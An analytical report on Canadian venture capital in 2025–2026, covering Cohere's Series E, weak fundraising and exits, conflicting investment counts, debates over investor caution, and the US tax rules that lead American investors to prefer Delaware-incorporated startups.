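On 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced a Series E with a target of C$7 billion, almost four times what the eleven funds raised in 2025. If it meets that target, the round would value the company at C$35.7 billion, including the new money. Cohere describes the round as the largest private financing by a Canadian technology company.

Dina (2026), in *'Frontier fatalism'*, names seven investors in Cohere's funding round, none of them a pension fund. Schwarz Group, a German retailer, leads the round and had already committed US$600 million, about C$840 million. The Canadian government, Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital are new investors, while Inovia, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before. Cohere has completed only a first close, in which some investors commit while the company looks for others. Its chief financial officer said this included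 "most of it", but Cohere would not give a figure.

The government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in stages, on condition that Cohere keeps its incorporation and headquarters in Canada, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). That is nearly as much as the eleven funds raised in total in 2025, but less than a quarter of the round.

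### Few exits, low returns and weak fundraising

Canadian funds are small partly because their limited partners have got little money back. Only 29 venture-backed companies had exits in 2025, none through an ordinary stock market listing. BDC's *Canada's Venture Capital Landscape 2026* (2026) links the shortage of exits to lower returns, slower investment and weaker fundraising.

A limited partner promises money to a fund, and the manager calls for it in instalments over several years. The limited partner normally expects cash from an older fund's exits while it is paying into a newer one. If those exits don't happen, it keeps paying in without getting money back, and may decline to join the manager's next fund. RBCx found that the managers of only a quarter of the 58 Canadian funds raised in 2021 had since raised another, half the long-term rate.

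Returns have fallen as well. The usual measure is the internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which investors' money has grown, counting the estimated value of shares the funds have not yet sold. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the ten-year figure for Canadian funds fell from 18.6% in 2021 to 12.1% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. BDC warned in 2025 that institutions might move their money elsewhere if returns dropped into single digits, and the figure for that year was 8.6%.

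An investment of C$1 million grows to about C$5.5 million in ten years at 18.6% a year, but only to C$2.3 million at 8.6%, which is a low return for money that an investor cannot withdraw. The comparison with 2021 exaggerates the decline, however, because that year was the peak of a boom in which unsold companies had very high valuations on paper.

Venture funds raised C$1.8 billion in 2025, down from C$6.4 billion in 2021, according to BDC. BDC may later revise the 2025 figure upward, as it did the 2024 figure, which went from C$2 billion across 17 funds to C$3 billion across 23. RBCx counted more money than BDC for both 2024 and 2025 but also found a large drop, from C$3.4 billion to C$2.1 billion, and called 2025 the worst year since 2016.

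RBCx estimates that the money promised to venture funds determines how much they can invest 12 to 24 months later, so the poor fundraising of 2025 should reduce Canadian investment in startups in 2026 and 2027. With less Canadian money for Series A and B rounds, fewer companies will grow large enough to go public or sell for a high price.

This self-reinforcing loop is plausible, but the Canadian figures alone cannot show how strong it is. John Rikhtegar of RBCx told BetaKit that the same difficulties were occurring "in every venture market". Limited partners had put too much into venture capital in 2021 and 2022, and strong stock markets then gave them an easier place to invest. But BDC found that the gap between Canadian and US returns was widening, which a worldwide slump would not explain.

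Exits have begun to recover. Sellers in disclosed deals received C$744 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to *VC exits show year-over-year improvement as acquisitions ramp up* (McLauchlan, 2026). Fundraising had not recovered by the middle of the year. CPE Analytics, a Canadian data company, counted C$917 million raised in the first half, of which C$450 million was an allocation to BDC. Two firms, Lumira Ventures and Version One Ventures, raised about two-thirds of the rest, which left roughly C$160 million for all other private funds.

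Some Canadian fund managers have sought limited partners in the United States. McIntyre (2024), in *'I need to follow the money'*, describes Alex Tong, a Toronto investor who set up a new venture firm in Delaware because more money was available to new managers in the United States. A Canadian fund can raise money from Americans, but it may need a separate US entity to hold their investment. Ian Whytock, a Halifax manager, was considering setting up in Delaware to avoid this, although he intended to back only Canadian companies. Boris Wertz of Version One said he had no trouble raising foreign money while based in Vancouver, but his firm already had several large exits, a record that a manager with a first fund lacks.

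### US investors in 2025 and 2026

US investors joined 25% of Canadian venture deals in 2025, down from 32% in 2024, according to CVCA data that McIntyre reports. They joined about two-thirds of deals over C$50 million, the lowest share in a decade. Six of the 14 largest rounds had no US investor.

The overall share was close to its pre-pandemic average of 24%, so 2025 looks more like the end of an unusual period than a withdrawal from Canada. Matt Roberts of RBCx said US firms were investing in fewer companies, often in AI, but not necessarily putting less money into each. Some were also buying shares from existing shareholders, and the data may not include those sales. Senia Rapisarda, of the private equity firm HarbourVest, had seen US interest fall in middling deals but not in the best ones.

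Unlike the deal figures, the 2026 figures for money invested suggest that Canadian companies were relying more on the United States as the year went on. Wealth Professional's *Canadian VC funding falls 12% in H1 2026 as global investors retreat*, which reports CPE's data, gives the US share of funding as 40% in the first quarter and 56% in the second. Investors from other countries pulled back. Only 25 countries or regions took part in Canadian deals in the first half, compared with 55 in 2025, although part of that fall may come from comparing six months with a full year.

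### Why two counts of early 2026 disagree

CVCA reported that venture investment in Canada rose by 17% in the first half of 2026, while CPE reported that it fell by 12%. Their 2026 figures are close, and they disagree mostly about 2025. The 2025 amounts below are calculated from each source's 2026 total and percentage change.

| First half of the year | CVCA | CPE |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested in 2025 | about C$2.30 billion | about C$2.82 billion |
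| Money invested in 2026 | C$2.69 billion | C$2.48 billion |
| Change | +17% | –12% |
| Deals in 2026 | 250 | 248 |

The most likely explanation is secondary sales, which bring a company no new money. CVCA stopped counting these sales as venture investment at the end of 2025. They totaled C$1.3 billion that year, including C$500 million for shares in Jane Software and C$337 million for shares in StackAdapt. If CPE still included such sales, one or two large ones in early 2025 would account for the extra half a billion dollars. CPE recorded none in the first half of 2026, so its total would have fallen even if companies had raised as much new money as before.

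CPE's 2026 national total of C$2.48 billion is doubtful. Wealth Professional gives C$1.609 billion for Ontario, C$508 million for British Columbia and C$491 million for Quebec, which comes to C$2.61 billion for those three provinces alone. The percentages for Ontario and for early-stage companies both imply a national total of about C$2.8 billion. Either the headline figure is wrong or it leaves out some financing that the breakdowns include.

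The number of deals fell in both sources. CVCA's count for the first half dropped for the fifth year in a row, and CPE's fell from 306 to 248. The rise in CVCA's dollar total therefore came from larger rounds, such as Beacon Software's C$313 million.

CVCA counted about C$1.6 billion of venture investment in 147 deals in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total for the first nine months to C$4.3 billion in 397 deals. Companies had raised about C$4.2 billion in 406 deals in the same period of 2025, so investment was nearly flat before Cohere's round, which falls in the fourth quarter. If Cohere raises the full C$7 billion by the end of December and CVCA counts all of it, the total for 2026 will be at least C$11.3 billion, the most since 2021, when it reached a record C$15.7 billion.

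### The case for five times as much AI investment

In *The Rise of the Canadian Venture Scientist*, Marceau, Létourneau and colleagues estimate that Canada received about C$2 billion in AI venture capital in 2024, less than 2% of the world total, even though it has 10% of the world's top AI researchers. The report comes from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the consulting firm Bain & Company. It calls for AI venture investment to rise fivefold, to about C$10 billion a year.

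Marceau and colleagues want more researchers to become "venture scientists", who turn their discoveries into companies. Universities would teach them how to start a business and pair them with experienced entrepreneurs, and large Canadian companies would be the new companies' first customers. Pension and private equity funds would "rapidly allocate a material portion" of their portfolios to funds that back young AI and other science-based companies. They also ask governments for more computing infrastructure and easier immigration for skilled workers.

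The share remains below 2%, and was 1.2% in 2025 according to Stanford HAI. The fivefold target is harder to defend, because investors look for companies that could grow enormously, and a country can have excellent researchers without having many such companies. The target is also out of date. C$10 billion is more than Canadian companies in all industries combined raised in 2025, but it would have been less than 3% of that year's AI venture capital by the OECD's count. To reach 10%, Canadian AI companies would have needed to raise about C$36 billion.

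Marceau and colleagues say the main obstacle is a lack of coordination between researchers, investors and companies, although Mila's own survey of its community identified funding as a primary barrier. They also ask for money at the earliest stages, while BDC and CVCA see the greater shortage among companies that have already raised seed money. The National Angel Capital Organization, which represents angel investors, wants new federal money to go to the youngest companies.

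More money for later rounds could help both groups. Soltys (2026), in *Canada needs growth-stage capital, too*, argues that US investors commit to young companies quickly partly because they expect other funds to pay for the next round. A Toronto seed fund has less reason to expect that when Series A and B investment has just fallen by a third. But the benefit would take years to reach a founder who needs C$500,000 now, and new managers of small seed funds would still have to find their own limited partners.

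## Are investors outside the United States too cautious?

Canadian and European founders often say that investors at home ask for revenue sooner than American investors do, take longer to decide and offer lower valuations. Investors who compete with Americans for Canadian deals agree that American valuations are higher. The idea that investors outside the United States simply dislike risk has much less support.

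### The complaint

Communitech's interview *View from the Loo* describes how Michael Litt, co-founder of the video software company Vidyard, raised about $500,000 in Silicon Valley and then asked a new Canadian fund for the rest of his seed round. The fund wanted to see more "traction", meaning evidence, such as sales or user growth, that customers want the product. Litt went back to the Valley and raised another $1.15 million. The interview does not specify the currency.

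*More Canadian-educated entrepreneurs leaving for the U.S* (Lowey, 2026) quotes Jesse Rodgers, who runs Barn Ventures, a fund in Waterloo, Ontario, as saying that Canadian institutions "won't move until success is already obvious". Rodgers has a business reason to say so, since his fund backs founders before they have incorporated.

The evidence that Canadian investors are slow is anecdotal. Nain Abdi, who moved his hiring company Colare from Waterloo to San Francisco, says in BetaKit's *It's "Valley or Bust" for Canada's young entrepreneurs* that things moved so much faster there than in Waterloo and Toronto that he and his colleagues at first thought "this must be a scam". *Why Founders Shouldn't Fundraise From VCs in Canada Without Traction*, a blog post by the investor Forum Ventures, describes Canadian angels as more risk averse than American ones, and their deals as slower, with stricter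 terms.

Patrick Lor of Panache Ventures, a Canadian venture firm, told McIntyre (2025), in *Canadian startups are addicted to American money*, that US investors were "still driving higher valuations" and dominating the rounds his firm most wanted to join. Michael Buhr, head of C100, which connects Canadian founders with Silicon Valley, said Canadian investors may offer less competitive terms because they assume local startups want their money.

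At a lower valuation, founders give up more of their company to raise the same amount. In its seed round, Harbord sold a 20% stake for C$3 million at a pre-money valuation of C$12 million. At C$17 million, the same investment would have bought 15%.

Some of these complaints are not specific to Canadian investors. Rob Khazzam, co-founder of the Canadian business finance company Float, says in Torys' *Venture financing report* (2026) that a company building a US business from Canada is "probably getting a discount", and that 95% of global investors have no interest in a business focused on Canada. Neumann, a Vancouver investor, blames "an entire generation of investors" in *A Hard Tech Renaissance is Happening and Canada Risks Missing Out* for rejecting companies that have no traction within 18 to 24 months. He finds this unreasonable because the average venture fund lasts more than 13 years.

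### Three possible explanations

Investors outside the United States may be less willing to take risks, turning down bets that an American would accept at the same odds. *Risk attitudes differ across countries* (Rzepczynski, 2025) summarises a study of 15 countries in which attitudes to risk differed widely and explained people's holdings of risky assets better than market performance did. However, the study was not about venture capitalists, who invest other people's money and may not share the risk attitudes of others in their country.

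Another possibility is that caution is rational for these investors. A manager with a small fund and few prospects of a large exit has to avoid losses, even if he or she likes taking risks.

Low valuations outside the United States may be accurate if companies there have weaker prospects because their customers and likely buyers are in other countries. Alhamad argues in *Bridging the AI Policy Gap* that Canadian AI startups struggle to find first customers at home, partly because the government is reluctant to become one. A Toronto company that must find its first customers in Chicago will probably spend more and take longer to grow.

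If taste is the problem, bolder investors would earn more money. If the problem is weak prospects, they would lose it.

### Why a fund may have to avoid losses

Ignoring fees, a fund that makes 20 equal investments and aims to return three times its money needs a total return of 60 times the size of one investment. If its best company returns 60 times the amount invested in it, the other 19 can fail. If the best returns 20 times, the other 19 must average about 2.1 times each.

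| Best company returns | Average needed from the other 19 | Average needed from the other 12 if seven fail |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 0 | 0 |
| 40 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 times | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |

The same arithmetic explains why an investor might insist on revenue. If a company has a 5% chance of succeeding and will otherwise be worth nothing, an investment that pays 60 times the stake on success returns three times the stake on average. If success pays only 20 times the stake, the average return is only the stake. To average three times the stake at that lower payoff, the investor needs companies with a 15% chance of success, and one way to find them is to wait until customers are paying.

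A fund that backs 20 companies, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 36% chance of backing no winners. With 100 companies, the chance is less than 1%. So managers who expect to be judged on one small fund have good reason to prefer companies that will probably return something.

Few American funds can ignore losses either. In a hypothetical portfolio that Scott Shane described for CFA Institute, only one company in 100 returned 50 times the investment, so most funds of 20 companies would not contain one. Investors therefore need some caution everywhere, and more where large exits are rare.

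### What European and American funds report

The best comparison of investors' behaviour comes from continental Europe. *Practices of European and American venture capitalists* (Le Pendeven, Verbouw and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 611 managers at independent venture firms in 2022 and compared their answers with those from a US survey of 2015–16.

| | Continental Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
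| Investments that failed | 34% | 32% |
| Investments that returned more than 10 times the money | 9% | 9% |
| Investments that ended in a stock market listing | 8% | 15% |
| Target return per year | 30% | 31% |
| Management teams met per investment made | 17 | 28 |
| Investors who call the business model important in choosing a company | 43% | 83% |
| Investors who call founders' commitment or passion important | 75% | 54% |
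| Investors who say competition from other funds affects valuations | 27% | 43% |

European investors had about as many failures and huge successes as American ones, whereas more cautious investors should have fewer of both. Among funds that specialise in young companies, where a dislike of risk should matter most, 36% of European investments failed, compared with 38% of American ones. Manigart's *45% of European VC investments fail or do not secure high returns* also puts the share of investments returning more than ten times the money at 9%, based on a survey of 885 European investors.

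In the survey, European investors were more likely than Americans to value founders' passion when choosing companies, and much less likely to value the business model. These answers also don't fit the stereotype that Americans bet on people while Europeans want to see a working business, although neither answer shows how much revenue an investor expects.

These results weaken the case that European investors dislike risk, but they cover only companies that received money. If European funds turned away half of the promising risky companies they saw, the ones they funded could still produce the same mix of failures and successes. The results are also self-reported, and the two surveys are about seven years apart.

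Le Pendeven and colleagues suggest that European funds may meet fewer teams because they are more risk-averse, rely more on referrals, or have too few suitable companies to choose from. Fewer meetings are not clearly a sign of caution. A European fund invests in about one of every 17 teams it meets and an American fund in one of every 28, so a founder who gets a meeting has better odds in Europe, though getting the meeting may be the harder part.

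The survey also leaves out Canada and the UK. It excludes British investors because the UK's legal system and business culture are closer to those of the United States. The same may be true of Canada, in which case Canadian investors would resemble American ones even more closely than continental Europeans do.

### Where the money is missing

If investors' dislike of risk were the main problem, the shortage of money should be worst for the youngest companies, which are the most likely to fail. In Canada the shortage seems to grow as companies get older. The National Angel Capital Organization (NACO, 2026) told a Senate committee that funding falls short by 30% at seed and 40% at Series A. NACO wants more public money for young companies, so it had no obvious reason to understate the seed gap. Sid Paquette of RBC similarly says that taxpayers support companies through research tax credits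 when failure is most likely, but domestic investors are missing when the companies reach a less risky stage.

The European figures follow the same pattern. In 2025, the median round was US$5.2 million in the United States and US$2.8 million in continental Europe, according to PitchBook data that Le Pendeven and colleagues cite. From a company's third round onward, the average was US$86.9 million in the United States and US$23.2 million in Europe.

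Small fund sizes, rather than investors' caution, explain this pattern well, because few small funds can afford a large stake in even a safe company.

The shortage also affects young companies. *Canada is creating more startups, but fewer are raising pre-seed capital* (Nichols, 2026) reports that company creation in Canada was on track to rise in 2026, possibly because of AI. Fewer startups are raising pre-seed capital, perhaps because investors have become pickier about the earliest rounds or because founders who use AI to write software need less money to start.

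### Terms and prices

Cautious investors can protect themselves through the terms of a deal. Torys compared the terms agreed by 84 Canadian startups in 2025 with those from the previous two years. In each year, more than 92% of deals used non-participating shares, which favour founders. Almost all of those shares gave investors a claim to their original money and no more. At most about one deal in ten gave anyone the right to have the shares bought back.

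Those terms seem milder than the ones reported in surveys of investors in Europe and the United States, where just over half said they used participating shares and nearly half said they used buy-back rights. The comparison is loose, because Torys counted deals in 2023–25 and the surveys covered investors' practices in earlier years. Still, it doesn't support the claim that Canadian venture funds demand unusually harsh terms. Angel investors may be different, since Torys looked only at rounds in which companies sold preferred shares.

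Valuations are harder to compare. *A Data-Driven Look at U.S. vs. European Early-Stage Fundraising*, by Equidam, a company that sells valuation tools, describes American startups as consistently raising larger rounds at higher valuations. But an American startup may be worth more because it is closer to its customers. A fair test would compare companies with similar products, revenue and growth.

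The survey of fund results provides indirect evidence. If European funds pay half as much as American funds for similar companies but earn the same multiples, their companies must also eventually sell for about half as much. That would suggest that the low prices reflected weaker prospects rather than a mistake.

Lor's account suggests the opposite. When American investors offer a company more than Canadian investors do, the company's prospects cannot fully explain the difference. The Americans may have larger funds, expect to add more value through their contacts, or be overpaying. Lor's evidence comes from one firm's experience and concerns the companies that Panache considers the best.

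Weak competition could also explain the lower Canadian offers. Buhr complained that Canadian investors assume founders will accept these offers, which is closer to complacency than to fear. The survey fits this explanation, since competition affected valuations for far fewer European investors than American ones. Lor said Panache would respond to its US rivals by becoming "a little more aggressive" and offering to lead more rounds.

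It is unclear how often Canadian funds compete with American investors. McIntyre cites PitchBook data in which US investors took part in 80% of Canadian deals in the first quarter of 2025. Axios' *Canada's VC industry hopes trade dispute sparks change* (2026) gives 28% for the first half of 2026. The different dates don't explain the gap, because CVCA's figure for 2025 was 25%. The databases probably cover different sets of deals.

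Rodgers cites another comparison from Y Combinator, a San Francisco programme that invests in very young companies. Its Canadian companies that flipped to a US parent reached roughly twice the average valuation of those that stayed incorporated in Canada. This could easily be a selection effect, because the most promising companies may have been the most likely to flip.

### Tolerance of failure

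Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, tested whether patient investors produce more innovative companies. They measured patience by how long a venture firm had kept funding earlier companies that it eventually wrote off, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The importance of tolerating failure* explains. Among venture-backed companies that went public, those with more patient investors were more innovative, especially in businesses with a high risk of failure. The study did not test whether this holds for companies that never went public.

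The research helps separate investors' preferences from their circumstances, though it does not compare countries. Tian and Wang found that shortages of capital and career worries made investors less tolerant of failure, and that inexperienced venture capital firms were the most affected. *Does failure tolerance matter* (Battistini and Haemmig, 2014) notes that young investors appeared to become more tolerant once those pressures eased. A new manager with a small fund in Toronto might therefore invest more boldly with a larger fund and a secure career.

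Tolerance in this sense is different from willingness to take the initial risk. In *Venture capital by the shores of Lake Como*, Glocer (2015) believes that American funds do better partly because they abandon weak companies sooner and move the money to stronger ones. Glocer, who has made more than 50 early investments on both sides of the Atlantic, calls these views intuitions. If they are right, Americans are quicker both to invest and to give up, so they would score as less tolerant of failure on Tian and Wang's measure.

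Investors' caution also changes with the economy, which a fixed national character would not explain. In BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian venture capital deals tumble as investors wait out uncertainty* (2025), David Kornacki of CVCA said that uncertainty had made investors less willing to take risks that year. RBCx says that higher interest rates made limited partners less keen to lock up their money in venture funds.

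Limits on how much risk pension funds and insurers may take could have a similar effect. These limits reduce the money that venture managers can raise, so a country's investors may look cautious even if its managers are willing to take risks. John Ruffolo, founder of the investment firm Maverix Private Equity, told a Senate of Canada committee in 2026 that the country faces "a structural failure in risk capital". If he is right, urging managers to take more risk will achieve little.

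### Do good Canadian companies get funded?

The usual defence of Canadian investors is that good companies do find money. Torys reports that valuations kept rising in 2025 even as the number of deals fell, and takes this as a sign that strong startups could still raise funds. In April 2026, CVCA told a Senate of Canada committee that results are strong when capital reaches the right companies. It cited a 2020 study by the accounting firm PwC, which found that productivity at 131 Canadian businesses backed by private equity grew about twice as fast as at comparable public companies. Private equity investors mostly buy into established businesses, and they choose ones they expect to grow.

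The defence is hard to disprove, because a company that fails for lack of money looks much like one that deserved to fail. Either side can cite Vidyard. Canadian institutions invested only after the company had raised seed money in Silicon Valley and hired senior staff. Without the American investors, it might not have lasted long enough to persuade the Canadian ones.

Good companies can also go unfunded because Canada has few venture funds. StartupNorth's *Risk Tolerance*, an old blog post, says the founder of the music service Pandora pitched to investors more than 300 times before one agreed, and assumes that Canada has about ten venture firms. If each investor independently has a 1% chance of saying yes, a founder who pitches to ten has about a 10% chance of finding one who agrees, while a founder who pitches to 300 has about a 95% chance, even though the investors are just as cautious.

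The founders' stories come from a biased sample. Litt and Abdi can say that Canadian investors were too cautious or too slow because American investors then welcomed them. Founders rejected in both countries cannot make the same claim, and neither can those whose American backers lost everything. A proper test would follow all the companies that Canadian funds rejected in a given year and compare American investors' returns on the ones they backed with the Canadian funds' returns on their own investments.

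## Why US investors prefer a Delaware company

An American who invests in a Delaware corporation may owe no US federal tax on the profit, while the same profit on shares in a Canadian company is taxable. Canadian shares can also require extra tax filings every year, and an investor who neglects them can owe much more tax. These differences matter most to wealthy individuals who invest in very young companies, and matter little to pension funds or to anyone investing in the huge rounds that AI model developers raise.

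### The exemption for small business stock

Suppose an American angel investor puts US$1 million into a young AI company and sells the stake five years later for US$11 million. If the company is Canadian, the angel owes US federal tax of 23.8% on the US$10 million gain, or US$2.38 million. The rate combines the top 20% rate on long-term capital gains with a 3.8% tax on investment income. If the company is a Delaware corporation and its shares are qualified small business stock (QSBS), the angel owes no federal tax on the gain. Dolson's *A Section 1202 Walkthrough* gives the same figure for the saving. Canadian shares would have to sell for about US$14.1 million to leave the angel with the same amount after tax.

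The rules are in section 1202 of the US tax code, which Congress amended in July 2025. San José State University's *§1202 Partial exclusion for gain from certain small business stock* reproduces the text with the changes marked. Investors previously had to hold their shares for more than five years to get any exemption. For shares acquired since the change, part of the gain is exempt after three years.

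| Time the angel holds the shares | Share of gain exempt | Federal tax on a US$10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| More than one year but less than three | None | US$2.38 million |
| Three years | 50% | US$1.59 million |
| Four years | 75% | US$0.80 million |
| Five years or more | 100% | None |

Selling after three years exempts half the gain but saves only a third of the tax, because the other half is taxed at a top rate of 28% instead of 20%.

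Each investor's exempt gain from any one company is capped at US$15 million or ten times what the investor paid for the shares, whichever is greater. The angel's cap is therefore US$15 million, while someone who had invested US$3 million could exempt up to US$30 million. *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025), a summary for Congress, says the amendment removed the ten-times alternative. But the amended statute still contains it, and Foley & Lardner's *One Big Beautiful Bill Updates to Qualified Small Business Stock Rules* also describes it as current law.

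The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 1040)* (2025) list several conditions for the company. It must be a domestic C corporation, meaning one formed in the United States that pays its own income tax. It must actively use at least 80% of its assets in a qualifying business, which excludes fields such as law, health care and finance. Its gross assets cannot exceed US$75 million before or immediately after it issues the shares. For shares issued before the 2025 change, the limit was US$50 million. The investor also has to buy the shares from the company, not from an existing shareholder.

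Gross assets are a company's cash plus the cost of its other property, less depreciation, so a company with a much higher valuation can still qualify. Harbord, the hypothetical Toronto company, was worth C$200 million after its Series B, or about US$143 million at C$1.40 to the US dollar, but had raised only C$58.4 million, or about US$42 million. If it had been a Delaware corporation from the start and had little debt, the San Francisco fund's shares could have been QSBS.

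A flip just before the Series B might not have had the same result. Property that shareholders contribute to a corporation counts toward the limit at its market value. A new Delaware parent that received all of Harbord's shares would probably have to count them at C$160 million, or about US$114 million, which is over the limit. A flip before the Series A would have kept the total, including the new money, to about US$43 million.

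Americans who already own shares in a Canadian company gain even less from a flip. Shares received in exchange for other shares generally don't qualify unless the original shares did. An American angel therefore has good reason to ask for a Delaware parent before investing instead of waiting to see whether the company succeeds.

None of the conditions depends on where the staff work. Under the statute, a subsidiary's assets and activities count as its parent's, so a Delaware corporation that operates entirely through a subsidiary in Toronto can qualify.

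An angel investor who loses money on a US startup can often deduct up to US$50,000 of the loss, or US$100,000 for a married couple, from ordinary income such as salary. If the company is Canadian, the loss can offset other capital gains but no more than US$3,000 a year of ordinary income.

### Who gains nothing from the exemption

US pension funds and university endowments generally pay no tax on such gains anyway, and corporations such as Nvidia cannot claim the exemption. Founders who live in Toronto and pay tax only in Canada do not benefit either, because the exemption does not reduce Canadian tax. Owning shares in a US parent can also make them ineligible for a Canadian exemption. A founder who moves to the United States and becomes taxable there could benefit.

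Partners in a venture fund can claim the QSBS exemption on their share of its gains if they were partners when the fund bought the shares. If tax-exempt institutions own 80% of a fund and US individuals own the rest, the exemption saves the individuals at most US$476,000 in total on a US$10 million gain, ignoring the manager's share of the profit. The people who run the fund usually invest some of their own money in it, so they may care more about the exemption than their largest limited partners do.

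The limit on assets also rules out most AI venture capital, because it excludes mega deals unless they are paid in instalments. A company that receives more than US$75 million in one payment exceeds the limit as soon as the money arrives. Early investors' shares remain eligible if the company later outgrows the limit.

### US rules on foreign companies

Congress also wrote rules to stop Americans from avoiding tax by holding investments through foreign companies. Foreign startups can fall under these rules by accident.

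A foreign company is a passive foreign investment company (PFIC) if at least 75% of its income is passive, such as interest, or if at least half of its assets produce passive income or are held for that purpose. Harbord could have met the income test after its seed round, when it had C$3 million in the bank and no customers. At 3% interest it would earn C$90,000 a year, its only income. New companies can get a one-year exception, but this may not be enough for an AI company that spends two or three years building its first product.

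If the angel's US$1 million stake is in a PFIC, the angel can owe more tax than on ordinary foreign shares. Under the default method, the angel spreads the US$10 million gain over the years of ownership and pays tax at ordinary income rates of up to 37%, plus interest on the tax for earlier years. The tax comes to about US$3.7 million before interest. These rules can apply even if the company stopped being a PFIC long before the sale.

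Investors can usually avoid this by making an election in the first year. They then pay tax each year on their share of the company's profits, and the gain on a later sale remains a capital gain. If the startup loses money, they have no profits to pay tax on, so the main burden is paperwork. The company must prepare a yearly statement under US tax rules, and the investor must file Form 8621. Even with the election, the angel would owe US$2.38 million on the sale, compared with nothing if the shares were QSBS.

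The other set of rules covers controlled foreign corporations (CFCs). A foreign company is a CFC if more than half of its votes or value belongs to US shareholders who each own at least 10%. These shareholders have to file Form 5471 every year, with details of the company's ownership and accounts, or face a penalty that starts at US$10,000. They may also owe tax on some of the company's income before the company pays them anything.

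After its Series B, Harbord has 21 million issued shares, not counting the 4 million reserved for employees. The San Francisco fund owns 24% of the issued shares, so Harbord is not a CFC. If a founder with half of the founders' shares moved to California and became a US taxpayer, US shareholders would own 43%. If an American fund had also replaced the Montreal fund in the Series A, they would own 67% and Harbord would be a CFC.

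The rules can also change after someone has invested. *Should Canadian entrepreneurs incorporate in the United States?* (Perey, Morse and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GILTI, a US tax on foreign companies' income that Congress created in 2017. The tax would have made some venture investors pay tax on money they had not received, but the Treasury narrowed it in 2019.

Lawyers disagree about how much of a burden these rules are. Torys says changes to the law in both countries have dealt with many of the tax problems, including those related to PFICs. Chad Bayne, a partner at the law firm Osler, says US investors in foreign companies still have more forms to file and may pay more tax (Hemmadi and McIntyre, 2026, *Y Combinator’s move to drop Canadian-incorporated startups hits a nerve up north*).

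The size of the investment probably explains much of this disagreement. If the extra filings cost US$1,500 a year, they add up to US$7,500 over five years. That is 15% of a US$50,000 investment but less than 0.1% of a US$10 million one.

### Familiar documents and courts

Lawyers for US funds know Delaware law and the National Venture Capital Association's model contracts, so they can review a Delaware deal quickly. Delaware also has a specialised business court, the Court of Chancery, whose many past decisions make the outcome of a dispute easier to predict. A US investor in an Ontario company may need to hire a second law firm to check the differences.

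The differences between Canadian and Delaware company law are fairly small. As Perey and colleagues explain, modern Canadian law follows many of the same principles as Delaware's. It differs on directors' duties, on when a class of shareholders votes separately, and on the oppression remedy, which lets a court intervene when a company treats shareholders unfairly. Canadian startups now commonly use contracts based on the American models, and these contracts address many of these differences as well as the PFIC and CFC rules.

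A Delaware company can also be easier to sell to an American buyer that wants to pay with its own shares. Canadian shareholders who exchange shares in a Canadian company for a foreign buyer's shares can owe Canadian tax immediately, even though they receive no cash. Lawyers can structure the deal to avoid this, but Perey and colleagues call the solution complex and costly, and some buyers may prefer to buy another company.

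### The Canadian rule that drove investors away before 2010

The advice to use a Delaware parent comes partly from a Canadian rule that no longer applies to most startups. Section 116 of Canada's Income Tax Act requires foreign sellers of certain Canadian property to notify the tax authorities. Until 2010, that property included shares in almost any private Canadian company. If the seller had no clearance certificate, the buyer generally had to withhold 25% of the price. In the C$500 million sale of Harbord, the buyer would have withheld C$25 million of the San Francisco fund's C$100 million.

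The treaty between the two countries often exempted US funds from Canadian tax, but a fund still had to prove that it was exempt, which could be slow if it had dozens of limited partners. Some investors routed their money through third countries or insisted that the company reorganise as a US corporation. Others avoided investing in Canada.

In 2010 Canada narrowed what section 116 covers. It now generally covers shares in a private company only if more than half of their value came from Canadian land, buildings or natural resources at some point in the previous five years. Shares in software companies rarely meet this test, though shares in an AI company that owns large data centres in Canada might.

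Canadian tax on foreign sellers is largely no longer a reason for investors to ask for a US parent, but the US rules on QSBS, PFICs and CFCs still favour a Delaware company, and Canada could not change those. John Ruffolo of Maverix, who lobbied for the Canadian change, goes further in BetaKit's *How a small change to Y Combinator’s terms sent waves*, arguing that investors no longer have a technical reason to ask for a US parent.

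### Y Combinator drops Canada, then restores it

Y Combinator, a startup programme in San Francisco, invests US$500,000 in each company for a 7% stake. After three months, founders present at Demo Day to many of Silicon Valley's best-known funds. By early 2026 Y Combinator had accepted 5,664 companies, and its directory listed 144 of them (2.5%) as headquartered in Canada.

For years Y Combinator accepted companies incorporated in the United States, Canada, the Cayman Islands or Singapore. Its website still listed Canada on 9 November 2025, according to Wealth Professional's *US startup kingmaker stops investing in Canada*, but no longer did by the end of the month. Y Combinator did not announce the change, which became public on 26 January 2026 when *Y Combinator is no longer investing in Canadian startups* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Canadian companies would now have to flip to take part.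 At the time, the directory showed 99 companies in the programme, none of them with headquarters in Canada.

Garry Tan, Y Combinator's Winnipeg-born chief executive, called the report's headline an exaggeration, according to BetaKit's *Y Combinator website no longer lists Canada*. He said the programme still funded many Canadians, but founders who wanted to raise money should convert their companies to Delaware corporations. The next day he added that they did not have to leave Canada to do so.

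Reaction in Canada was divided. Ruffolo said the change sent "the absolute wrong message" and blamed "administrative laziness" among investors. Harley Finkelstein, president of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, said that Y Combinator was only formalising what startups had done for years. Jordan Jocius, an investor and founder in the Waterloo area, started a petition for a national task force on startups. The petition had 273 signatures by noon the next day.

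Some founders in the programme had little regret about choosing Delaware. Pranav Bedi, whose company Moda makes tools for analysing the output of chatbots and AI agents, told Hemmadi and McIntyre that his investors would be American and that a US company would also be easiest for future investors.

Bayne called Y Combinator a startup "factory" that benefits from making every investment the same way. On a BetaKit podcast, Ruffolo suggested that Y Combinator also wanted to please the people who invest in its companies very early. Investors who write many small cheques have the most to gain from QSBS and are the least willing to deal with foreign tax forms.

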